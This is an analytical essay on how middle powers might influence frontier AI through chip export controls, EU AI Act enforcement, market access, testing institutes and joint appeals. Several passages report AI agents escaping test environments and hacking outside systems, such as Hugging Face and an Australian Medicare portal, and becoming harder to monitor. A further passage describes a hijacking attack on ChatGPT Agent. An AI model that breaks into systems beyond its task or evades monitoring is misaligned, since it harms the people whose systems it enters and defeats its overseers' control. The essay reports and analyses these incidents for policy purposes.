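China is also building its own lithography machines, but in small quantities. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, July 2026) reported that China had begun producing immersion DUV machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five lithography machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML. The ASML figure seems to cover only some of the company's products, since it sold 327 lithography machines of all kinds in 2025. Low and colleagues expect China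 to make immersion DUV machines on a commercial scale only in the mid-2030s.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says that further restrictions would speed up China's work on its own chipmaking machines. He has a commercial reason to say so, but his reasoning is sound. Chinese factories have little reason to buy a local machine when they can get a better one from ASML, and a ban gives local suppliers guaranteed customers.

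#### The dispute over the MATCH Act

In 2026 the Dutch began to resist more openly. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, and the United States would impose the restrictions itself if they did not. The bill covers servicing as well as sales. ASML's finance chief estimates that a complete ban on servicing in China would cut the company's revenue by 14–15%.

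According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, the bill's stated goal is to close gaps that let China buy advanced tools from suppliers outside the United States, which puts American producers at a disadvantage. So the Dutch are resisting partly to keep national control over exports and partly to protect ASML's sales.

The Dutch government's methods have been mild. It sent a trade delegation to lobby against the bill, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten raised the bill with Trump. In July the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*. Sjoerdsma sounded firmer by November. Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* reports that he told parliament the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce the law if Congress passed it, and would consider with the EU whether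 countermeasures were necessary.

Beijing has also threatened to retaliate. RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML* warns the Dutch to consider their vulnerability to Chinese measures if they accept the American controls. Controlling a chokepoint can therefore leave a country with less freedom, because both superpowers care so much about how the country uses it.

### Japan's restrictions on South Korea

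Japan's 2019 restrictions are a better test of what happens when a middle power uses a chokepoint on its own initiative. That July, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of photoresists, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide to South Korea. South Korean companies needed these materials to make chips and screens, and bought much of their supply from Japan.

Japan said it was worried about South Korea's export controls. South Korea called the measure retaliation for recent rulings by its Supreme Court, which had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan denied the connection, but the timing made that hard to believe.

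The restrictions alarmed South Korea's chip industry but did not shut it down. Japan still granted licences, and South Korean companies found other sources for some of the materials, including photoresist from Belgium. South Korea's government subsidised domestic production. Hydrogen fluoride was easier to replace than the most advanced photoresists, and its Japanese producers lost business. Many South Koreans also boycotted Japanese goods.

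Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, after South Korea proposed paying the victims from a Korean foundation instead of requiring the Japanese companies to pay. Japan could count this as a success, but the restrictions may have contributed little to it. The proposal took almost four years to come, and by then a new South Korean president who wanted better relations with Japan had taken office.

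South Korea adapted to the loss of some chemicals within months, while China is still far from replacing EUV machines after seven years. A threat to withhold a simple chemical is likely to lose its force much sooner than a threat to withhold EUV machines. The Japanese case also shows that a supplier can apply pressure without a full embargo, by making licences slow and uncertain. This pressure is easier to deny than an embargo and does less harm to both sides.

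### Data centres and cheap electricity

A country that hosts a data centre can switch it off faster than the Netherlands could stop chip production. Chatham House says affordable energy can raise a middle power's standing in AI. But a host country can usually affect only a small part of a company's computing power. If Norway cut the electricity to a Microsoft data centre, Microsoft could move much of the work to other countries and would probably build its next data centre elsewhere.

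A host country's position is strongest after a company has spent its money on a data centre, because the company cannot move the building. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, and the replacements usually come from American companies. The United States can block their export to a country that has interfered with an American data centre. This would be an obvious risk for the Gulf states, which needed US approval to get their existing chips.

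*KI-Chip-Exportregeln* (2026), a German stock-market article that relies on law firms' summaries, says that the American licensing rule of November 2026 applies to data centres anywhere in the world if they provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is roughly what 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which is small for a modern data centre. Existing operators have 90 days to obtain a licence. A Norwegian or Emirati company therefore needs permission from Washington to serve large Chinese customers from its own data centre.

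Hosting data centers would give countries more leverage if electricity became so scarce that AI companies could not build elsewhere. For now, hosting is more useful for getting access to models, as in the deals Leicht proposes, than for slowing AI development.

### Which countries have leverage, and for how long

The Netherlands and Taiwan have the most leverage over frontier AI. The Netherlands controls the product that would take longest to replace, and Taiwan could cause the quickest shortage. South Korea has somewhat less leverage because Micron also makes high-bandwidth memory. Japan's leverage varies by product. Zeiss gives Germany more leverage than people usually recognise. The Gulf and Nordic countries have little.

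The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have more leverage if they restricted supplies together. American companies would have few other suppliers, and Washington would have to punish five allies at once if it retaliated. But the five want different things from the United States, and three of them need its protection. ORF Middle East's *ASML Bottleneck* proposes a different group, in which Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India would combine materials, manufacturing, money and talent. The group would aim for independence in chipmaking, which would not by itself make frontier AI safer.

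The Dutch monopoly on EUV machines may well last beyond the period that worries people most. Coxon wrote about a disaster by the end of this decade, and Low and his co-authors do not expect commercial Chinese EUV machines until the late 2030s. It is unclear, though, whether any Dutch government would accept the economic damage of withholding supply.

Supplier countries would probably find it easier to get new models tested than to get frontier development halted. The Dutch and Japanese export restrictions don't show whether they could do either, because neither government was asking for AI safety rules. The Dutch limits were part of an American effort to slow Chinese chipmaking, and Japan's grew out of a dispute with South Korea.

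Most countries have nothing comparable to withhold and could not acquire it quickly. In ASML's early years, Dutch government subsidies paid for about half of its research. Tensions between the United States and Japan later helped the company by keeping Nikon and Canon out of the American research group that developed EUV. A country like Kenya could not reproduce these conditions even if it had the money. Its best chance of influencing the chip supply is to persuade one of the few countries that control part of it, and those countries have so far used their export controls for purposes other than reducing AI risk.

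## Laws and market access: what regulators elsewhere have changed at AI companies

A country with no chip factories may still have customers that AI companies want to keep. Its government can tell a foreign developer to meet certain conditions or stop selling there. It regulates sales in its own territory, so it doesn't need authority over California to do this. But the threat works only if the company would lose more by leaving than by obeying.

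Regulators outside the United States and China have already changed how AI companies handle personal data, and probably how quickly they admit to accidents. None is publicly known to have made a company slow down its frontier research. The EU has the strongest law, but by early December 2026 it had used its rules for the most advanced models only to ask questions.

### When one market's rules spread to others

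The EU requires phones to charge through a USB-C port, and in 2023 Apple put the port in its new iPhones everywhere rather than make a separate model for Europe. This is an example of the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread abroad because companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. When another EU law made Apple accept rival app stores in 2024, Apple at first did so only in Europe, because it is cheap to change software for one region.

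Anu Bradford, the law professor at Columbia University who named the effect in 2012, gives five conditions for it.

| Condition | What it means | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Companies lose a lot by leaving | Yes. The EU has about 450 million people, many of them well off. |
| Capable regulator | Officials can check companies and punish them | Partly. The EU has strong powers but few technical staff. |
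| Strict rules | The rules demand more than those elsewhere | Yes, compared with US federal law. |
| Targets that cannot move | The rules apply to sales to local customers, not to activities a company can relocate | Yes for sales to Europeans, no for research in California. |
| Indivisible product | One version for everyone is cheaper than two | Yes for training a model, no for filters and features. |

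As Leicht notes, companies rarely build a separate product for one market, so a rule about training could change the model that Americans use. A rule requiring tests before release could do the same, because a company that found a dangerous flaw while testing for the EU would struggle to justify selling the model in the United States. Rules about what a chatbot shows its users are less likely to affect other countries, since a company can add a filter for European accounts.

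A company can also release a model in the United States first and in Europe after the tests, which delays access for Europeans without making anyone else safer.

### The powers of the AI Office

The EU's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office, part of the European Commission, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, biological and nuclear incidents and loss of control among these risks.

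According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can demand documents from a company and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model with independent experts and access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can tell the company to fix the problem. At the extreme, it can have the company restrict sales of the model, withdraw the model or recall it.

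The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* applies the same limit to a company that does not properly answer a request for information. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The Commission can use these powers to have a model taken off the European market, but it cannot make the developer delete the model elsewhere. If the developer has published the model's weights, people will also keep the copies they have downloaded.

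The office may also lack the people to use its powers well. Pisonero Hernández reported before August that 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In a report cited by Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Pour Demain and other groups later complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Uuk (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*) reports that they want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for example about how much computing power a company has used.

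### What the Commission has done so far

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face a few weeks before Brussels' new powers to enforce the AI Act took effect. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* quotes an association of small European technology companies complaining that Europe's response had been "silence".

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

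On 11 September, three days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier sounded much tougher, saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (AWP, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

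In October it emerged that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, among other companies. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient. On 6 November it sent the two companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, how far they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

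Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had sent reports, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)), which limits what the reporting duty can reveal.

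The Commission received the two companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. It had not yet fined either company or restricted any of their models.

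Formal proceedings would have to settle whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research done before a product goes on sale, and the hacks happened during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers say the exemption covers testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. KultureGeek cites Article 55, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them.

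If the lawyers are right, the law has a serious gap, because an AI system could escape human control during training, long before anybody in Europe could buy it.

The EU's record with social media suggests any fine is years away. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. At that pace, a case against OpenAI that began in January 2027 would end around the start of 2029.

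### Duties that the EU postponed

The AI Act also has rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for loans. These rules were due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. It also gave providers of existing AI systems four extra months to add machine-readable labels to the content those systems generate, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

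The official reason for the long delay was that technical standards were not ready. There was also political pressure. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including ASML and Airbus, had asked for a two-year pause, and the US government disliked the law too. It is hard to tell how much each of these mattered, but the delay was not just a concession to the US government. It also did not change the duties of frontier developers.

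In the same package of amendments, the EU banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission had already opened an investigation into X in January 2026, after such images made with its Grok tool spread on the platform (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). The ban took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to 7% of turnover. That day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)).

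So the EU can still pass strict rules quickly when the harm is obvious and few people will defend the product. Doing this would be harder for a danger that has not yet appeared.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said the company had no legal basis for using the data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later.

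By then OpenAI had added an age check for Italians, a fuller privacy notice, and a form Europeans could use to object to the use of their data in training. A few days earlier it had let users everywhere turn off their chat history, which kept those conversations out of training. The timing suggests Italy's order played a part, but OpenAI may have planned the feature anyway.

OpenAI had little revenue to lose in Italy. When the authority fined it €15 million in December 2024, the company objected that the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period. But Italy was enforcing a privacy law that applies throughout the EU. The French and Spanish authorities had begun looking into ChatGPT while it was offline in Italy, so OpenAI had to consider what other European regulators might do if it ignored the Italians. Kenya could issue an identical order, but it would not have 26 other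 countries enforcing the same law.

The changes concerned privacy and were cheap to make. Italy did not ask OpenAI to delay its next model.

### Products that reached Europe late

Companies sometimes respond to European rules by keeping a product out of Europe. Google left the EU out when it opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023. Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information, and Google launched Bard in the EU in July after changing its privacy notices and user controls. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back new AI features because of an EU competition law, and brought them to European iPhones the following April. Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could interpret images, and complained that European regulation was unpredictable.

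Companies may delay these launches because they need time to comply, as Google apparently did, or because they hope disappointed customers will blame the regulator. The product still exists either way, so keeping a model out of Europe may protect Europeans' data, but it would not protect them from a model that hacks computers from a server in Virginia.

Meta also refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, and Christoph notes that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

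### Australia and the Medicare breach

Australia had no AI law to enforce when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government website. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards and had been tasked with researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in parliament.

- On 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system.
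- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of billions of agent runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox that the agency Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day.
- On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney.
- In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review.

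OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the breach, and knew about it for at least 29 of those days. In that time its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, without raising the subject, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which cites Guardian Australia. The government was also slow to pass on the news, which reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

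Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests and will notify those affected even before it fully understands an incident. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, which cites the BBC, he said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. If so, OpenAI had become much faster at reporting break-ins but had not stopped them.

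It is unclear how much credit Australia deserves for this. OpenAI already had good reason to improve its monitoring after the Hugging Face hack. But at the hearing, a senior executive had to explain the delay in public and commit the company to faster notice. OpenAI and Anthropic also told parliament they would welcome a law on reporting such breaches.

The November plan includes a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties. It also includes deadlines for reporting incidents and possibly a new crime of failing to prevent an AI system from breaking the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Medicare breach itself broke no current law and that OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences. The government now expects to introduce the legislation in 2027.

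Australia has also refused to exempt AI training from copyright law, and told OpenAI and Anthropic to negotiate licences instead (Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*). Even so, Kwon said in October that OpenAI was setting up a local team.

### Why it is easier to obtain tests than a halt

Suppose an AI company earns $10 billion a year, $3 billion of it in a coalition of countries, and ignore the cost of serving those customers. The coalition could demand that the company test every new model before release, which would cost $0.7 billion a year, including the cost of delay. Or it could demand that the company halt frontier development. If the company complied, its rivals would overtake it, which would put its whole business at risk.

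| Demand | Yearly cost of obeying | Yearly cost of leaving | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | $0.7 billion | $3 billion | Obey |
| Halt to development | Up to $10 billion | $3 billion | Leave |

A much smaller coalition could also obtain the tests if it provided more than 7% of the company's revenue, or $0.7 billion a year. Kenya might provide only 0.1%, or $10 million, so the company would rather leave Kenya than run tests just for that country. But once the company has tested a model for the coalition, Kenya could require the same results at almost no extra cost.

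In this example, the risk of losing the market influences the company more than the fine does. The largest possible fine is 3% of turnover, or $0.3 billion, so a company that cared only about money would rather pay it every year than spend $0.7 billion on tests. It complies because it might otherwise lose $3 billion in sales.

The company also has to believe the threat. If it sees a 50% chance that the coalition will exclude it, ignoring the rule has an expected cost of $1.5 billion, so it will test. If it sees a 10% chance, the expected cost is only $0.3 billion, so it will not. Testing and ignoring the rule have the same expected cost when the chance is about 23%.

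The figure for a halt assumes that rivals continue. If every leading company had to stop at once, each would lose much less, and the executives who backed slower development in September might even welcome the halt. But the coalition would also have to bind Chinese companies, some of which may sell little in its markets.

### A joint market and the American response

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr have proposed a similar coalition in an article that PYMNTS summarises in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would make access to their combined markets conditional on safety requirements. Companies would have to test models before deployment and submit to independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and an incident-monitoring system.

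This would address the weakness of small markets. It could also make tests cheaper if every member accepted the same results. However, most of these countries would first have to pass laws like the EU's, and some may care more about attracting data centres.

The main objection is that the United States could punish the coalition. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. In June 2025 he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The threat of tariffs makes it riskier for the coalition to insist on the tests, though the tests cost the company the same. It also gives the company a reason to think that the coalition will back down, and in the example the company needs to be only 77% sure of that to ignore the rule.

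Governments do not always give in. The EU fined X €120 million in December 2025 despite American warnings, and Washington responded by barring former EU commissioner Thierry Breton from the United States. Retaliating against many countries at once would also be more expensive for Americans than retaliating against Canada alone. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU hopes for more cooperation now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress, although Trump still has considerable power over tariffs.

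A government that resisted pressure to loosen its AI rules would probably have its voters' support, since majorities in most countries want AI regulation. That support might weaken if tariffs led to job losses or people lost access to ChatGPT.

Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks governments should start with the laws they already have. Responding to September's joint appeal for international oversight, he said that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce European law and existing laws against hacking. He argues that the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions (cash.ch).

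He is right that this is faster. The AI Office sent its first questions within a month of gaining its powers, while the joint appeal only asked UN members to consider creating an international body. But existing laws may cover less than he hopes. Australian police didn't investigate the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, and hacking laws usually apply only if a person meant to break in. The AI Act's research exemption may cover the tests in which agents escaped. A Chinese company that sells nothing in Europe also has no reason to fear a European fine, but a treaty could cover it if China signed.

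## Testing institutes, summits and joint appeals

A country that cannot withhold chips or close a large market can still test AI models, gather evidence, host summits and sign appeals. These activities work only if companies or other governments choose to respond. They provide evidence about how much power such countries have, but not about whether their citizens feel powerless.

Expertise and diplomacy can put a subject on governments' agendas, give governments information they lacked, secure commitments from governments or companies, or change conduct, for example by getting a model repaired or its release postponed. Only changed conduct makes frontier AI safer by itself, and governments can achieve the other three effects without it.

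| Activity | Agenda-setting | Information | Commitments | Changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Yes, a lot | Voluntary access to models | Some repairs to safeguards, no known delay to a release |
| International AI Safety Report | Some | Yes | None | None traceable |
| UN scientific panel | Some | A little so far | None | None traceable |
| September 2026 appeal | Yes | No | None | None traceable |
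| Summits since 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, all voluntary | Some companies published safety policies |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Yes | Promised | Yes, all voluntary | Too early to tell |
| Britain's G20 plan | Yes | Promised | Not yet | Not yet |

### What Britain's institute tests and publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier models since November 2023. Developers give it models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Its staff measure what a model can do, such as how long a hacking task it can finish without help. They also try to get past the safeguards meant to block dangerous requests.

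The UK AI Security Institute released its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drawing on two years of tests. In 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Mythos Preview and warned that the model had an "unprecedented" ability to carry out cyberattacks. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* notes that the model did better with more computing power. But the testers had told the model what to attack and given it access to the system, so the result does not show that it would break into a well-defended company by itself. The British government then wrote an open letter urging company boards to treat cybersecurity as a priority.

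The institute later published a post on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, after Anthropic had admitted the break-ins. Testers who need a company's permission have a reason to be tactful about its products, so this post is a good sign of independence.

The institute's most influential document of the year may be a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, which he cited in parliament on 30 November. The institute wrote that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". It was "highly uncertain", but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham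 used the letter to argue for an international agreement, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair.

### Whether tests change what companies do

Companies fix some of the flaws that government testers find. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that its work with the American and British institutes led to stronger safeguards in widely used products. That work included joint attempts to defeat the company's protections against biological misuse.

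One of its examples shows how outside testing can help. CAISI, the American institute, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But when they combined the flaws with a way to hijack the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

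That example is specific enough to be convincing, but it concerns an American body. British ministers make the same claim for their own institute. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan describes working with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before AI is widely used. OpenAI and the minister both benefit from presenting the tests as a success, and it is hard to know which flaws OpenAI would have found without them.

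No company is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a release because of the British institute's findings. OpenAI postponed its latest model at the end of September because of its own researchers' concerns. The institute had tested OpenAI's previous model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. It may have improved Astra's safeguards, but it had no power to stop the release.

### When a company withdraws access

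On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for a small group of approved partners. The British institute did not get to test it. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The institute could not test the model as a paying customer, because Anthropic was not selling it to the public.

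Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, either the Americans tested Astra before the British did, or they made an exception.

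Anthropic faced no penalty in Britain because the agreements were voluntary. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Prime Minister Burnham in parliament about the missing model. In the part of the reply quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Burnham talked about AI's risks and benefits in general.

Britain responded mainly by lobbying Washington, and by 12 October it had regained access to models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a Telegraph report that Narayan had lobbied for the change. He gave some credit to a summit with King Charles, where ministers had talked to technology executives.

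This is one of the few cases in which a middle power seems to have changed an American decision about frontier AI. But the US government may have been softening its position anyway. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), Trump's new AI task force had said three days earlier that developers must report security incidents. The Americans also gave up little, since the companies were still free to release whatever they liked.

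Narayan admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Requiring access by law could make it more secure. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, suggests in IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. That might work against a reluctant company, but it would work less well if the US government had forbidden the company to share the model, because the company would then have to leave Britain to obey both governments.

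Cooperation between institutes would not solve this problem either. The UK AI Security Institute announced closer work with its Australian counterpart in May and with Germany in June. These partners can share methods and staff, but Anthropic had told the British that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so a German or Australian institute could not have helped them.

### Two scientific panels

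The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. About 100 experts write it under Yoshua Bengio. Governments nominate an advisory panel, but the writers decide what goes in. They make no policy recommendations. Its readers are mainly officials, advisers and summit delegates, including those who met in Ottawa to discuss it.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all regions. The General Assembly appointed them to serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has pointed to the panel as a source of evidence on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). President Lula also cited the panel in his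 UN speech.

Both panels have given politicians something to cite, but it is much harder to trace a decision by OpenAI or Google to either. The UN panel has had only a few months to influence companies, but the Safety Report first appeared in January 2025. Part of the reason is that the experts mostly work from published research and do not test unreleased models themselves. By the time they describe a danger, the company concerned has probably known about it for months. Guterres has encouraged staff at frontier labs and safety institutes to engage with the UN panel, which could shorten the delay if they agree.

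These panels may be most useful to the governments with the fewest experts. A Kenyan ministry that cannot afford a testing institute can read the same summary of the evidence as the British cabinet, for free. That helps Kenya prepare for AI risks and argue its case at the UN, but it gives Kenya no new way to pressure a company in California.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), makes three demands.

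1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new international institution. It would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

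Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and checks that states are not secretly building nuclear weapons, according to Anews.

The signatories do not ask for a pause or a slowdown. Their first demand is that companies adopt "mandatory" tests, which is slightly odd because only a government can make tests mandatory. They could have promised to pass laws requiring such tests at home, but they did not. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the appeal is not binding, creates no UN agency and does not specify the thresholds, so governments would still have to negotiate all of this.

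#### Who signed and who did not

News reports disagree about how many countries signed. The official list of 21 September has 22 names, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries. Either another country had joined by then or the count includes Finland twice.

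The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the appeal. The American and Chinese absences matter most, because the appeal is about companies that those two countries control, but the others weaken it too. Of the five places with the most leverage over AI chips, the Netherlands and Germany signed, while Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did not. The Dutch and German leaders did not threaten to withhold anything to back their demands.

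The range of countries is more impressive. Chatham House notes that the signatories include both democracies and non-democracies. It calls the appeal "just a call to action", but says it may still show that middle powers are building the networks they need. Kenya, Kazakhstan and Moldova rarely feature prominently in discussions of frontier AI, but their leaders evidently thought signing was worth the small effort. This is mild evidence against the idea that less powerful governments have given up.

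Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch makes a more basic criticism in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argues that the politicians have misunderstood the problem, because society is losing control of the companies rather than of the technology. The appeal's first demand is addressed to companies, which partly meets his criticism, but the appeal has no means of making them comply.

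#### What followed by December

Guterres, the head of the UN, endorsed the idea of a new institution on the day of the launch. This was a modest success in agenda-setting, because he had already named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats five days earlier. By early December the UN had not created the institution.

France, which had not been among the first signatories, came closest to producing a result. On 9 November President Macron held a meeting in Paris and online with about 50 participants, including the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The US treasury secretary and executives from seven companies also took part. The meeting ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

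Companies signed the Paris Call, an important step beyond the September appeal. Developers promised to disclose the known risks of their advanced models, help qualified independent experts evaluate them, and set up ways to shut them down. Participants also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public database. Governments plan to offer whistleblowers confidential channels, and promised to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm, including across borders. The liability promise could matter a lot to a country like Australia after the Medicare breach.

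Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) names Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies, and notes that the French presidency gave no timetable and no penalties for breaking the promises. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways.

It is unclear how much the September appeal contributed to this. Five of the countries whose leaders attended had signed it, and both texts include independent testing and incident reporting. But the French presidency presented the meeting as a continuation of talks at the G7 summit in June. The appeal's boldest idea was a new international institution, but the Paris meeting produced only a promise to study a mechanism for cooperation.

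### Did the appeal influence the United States and China?

On 25 September, four days after the appeal, the US government announced its AI dialogue and incident channel with China. If the appeal had helped bring these about, 20 countries with little power over AI companies would have influenced both governments.

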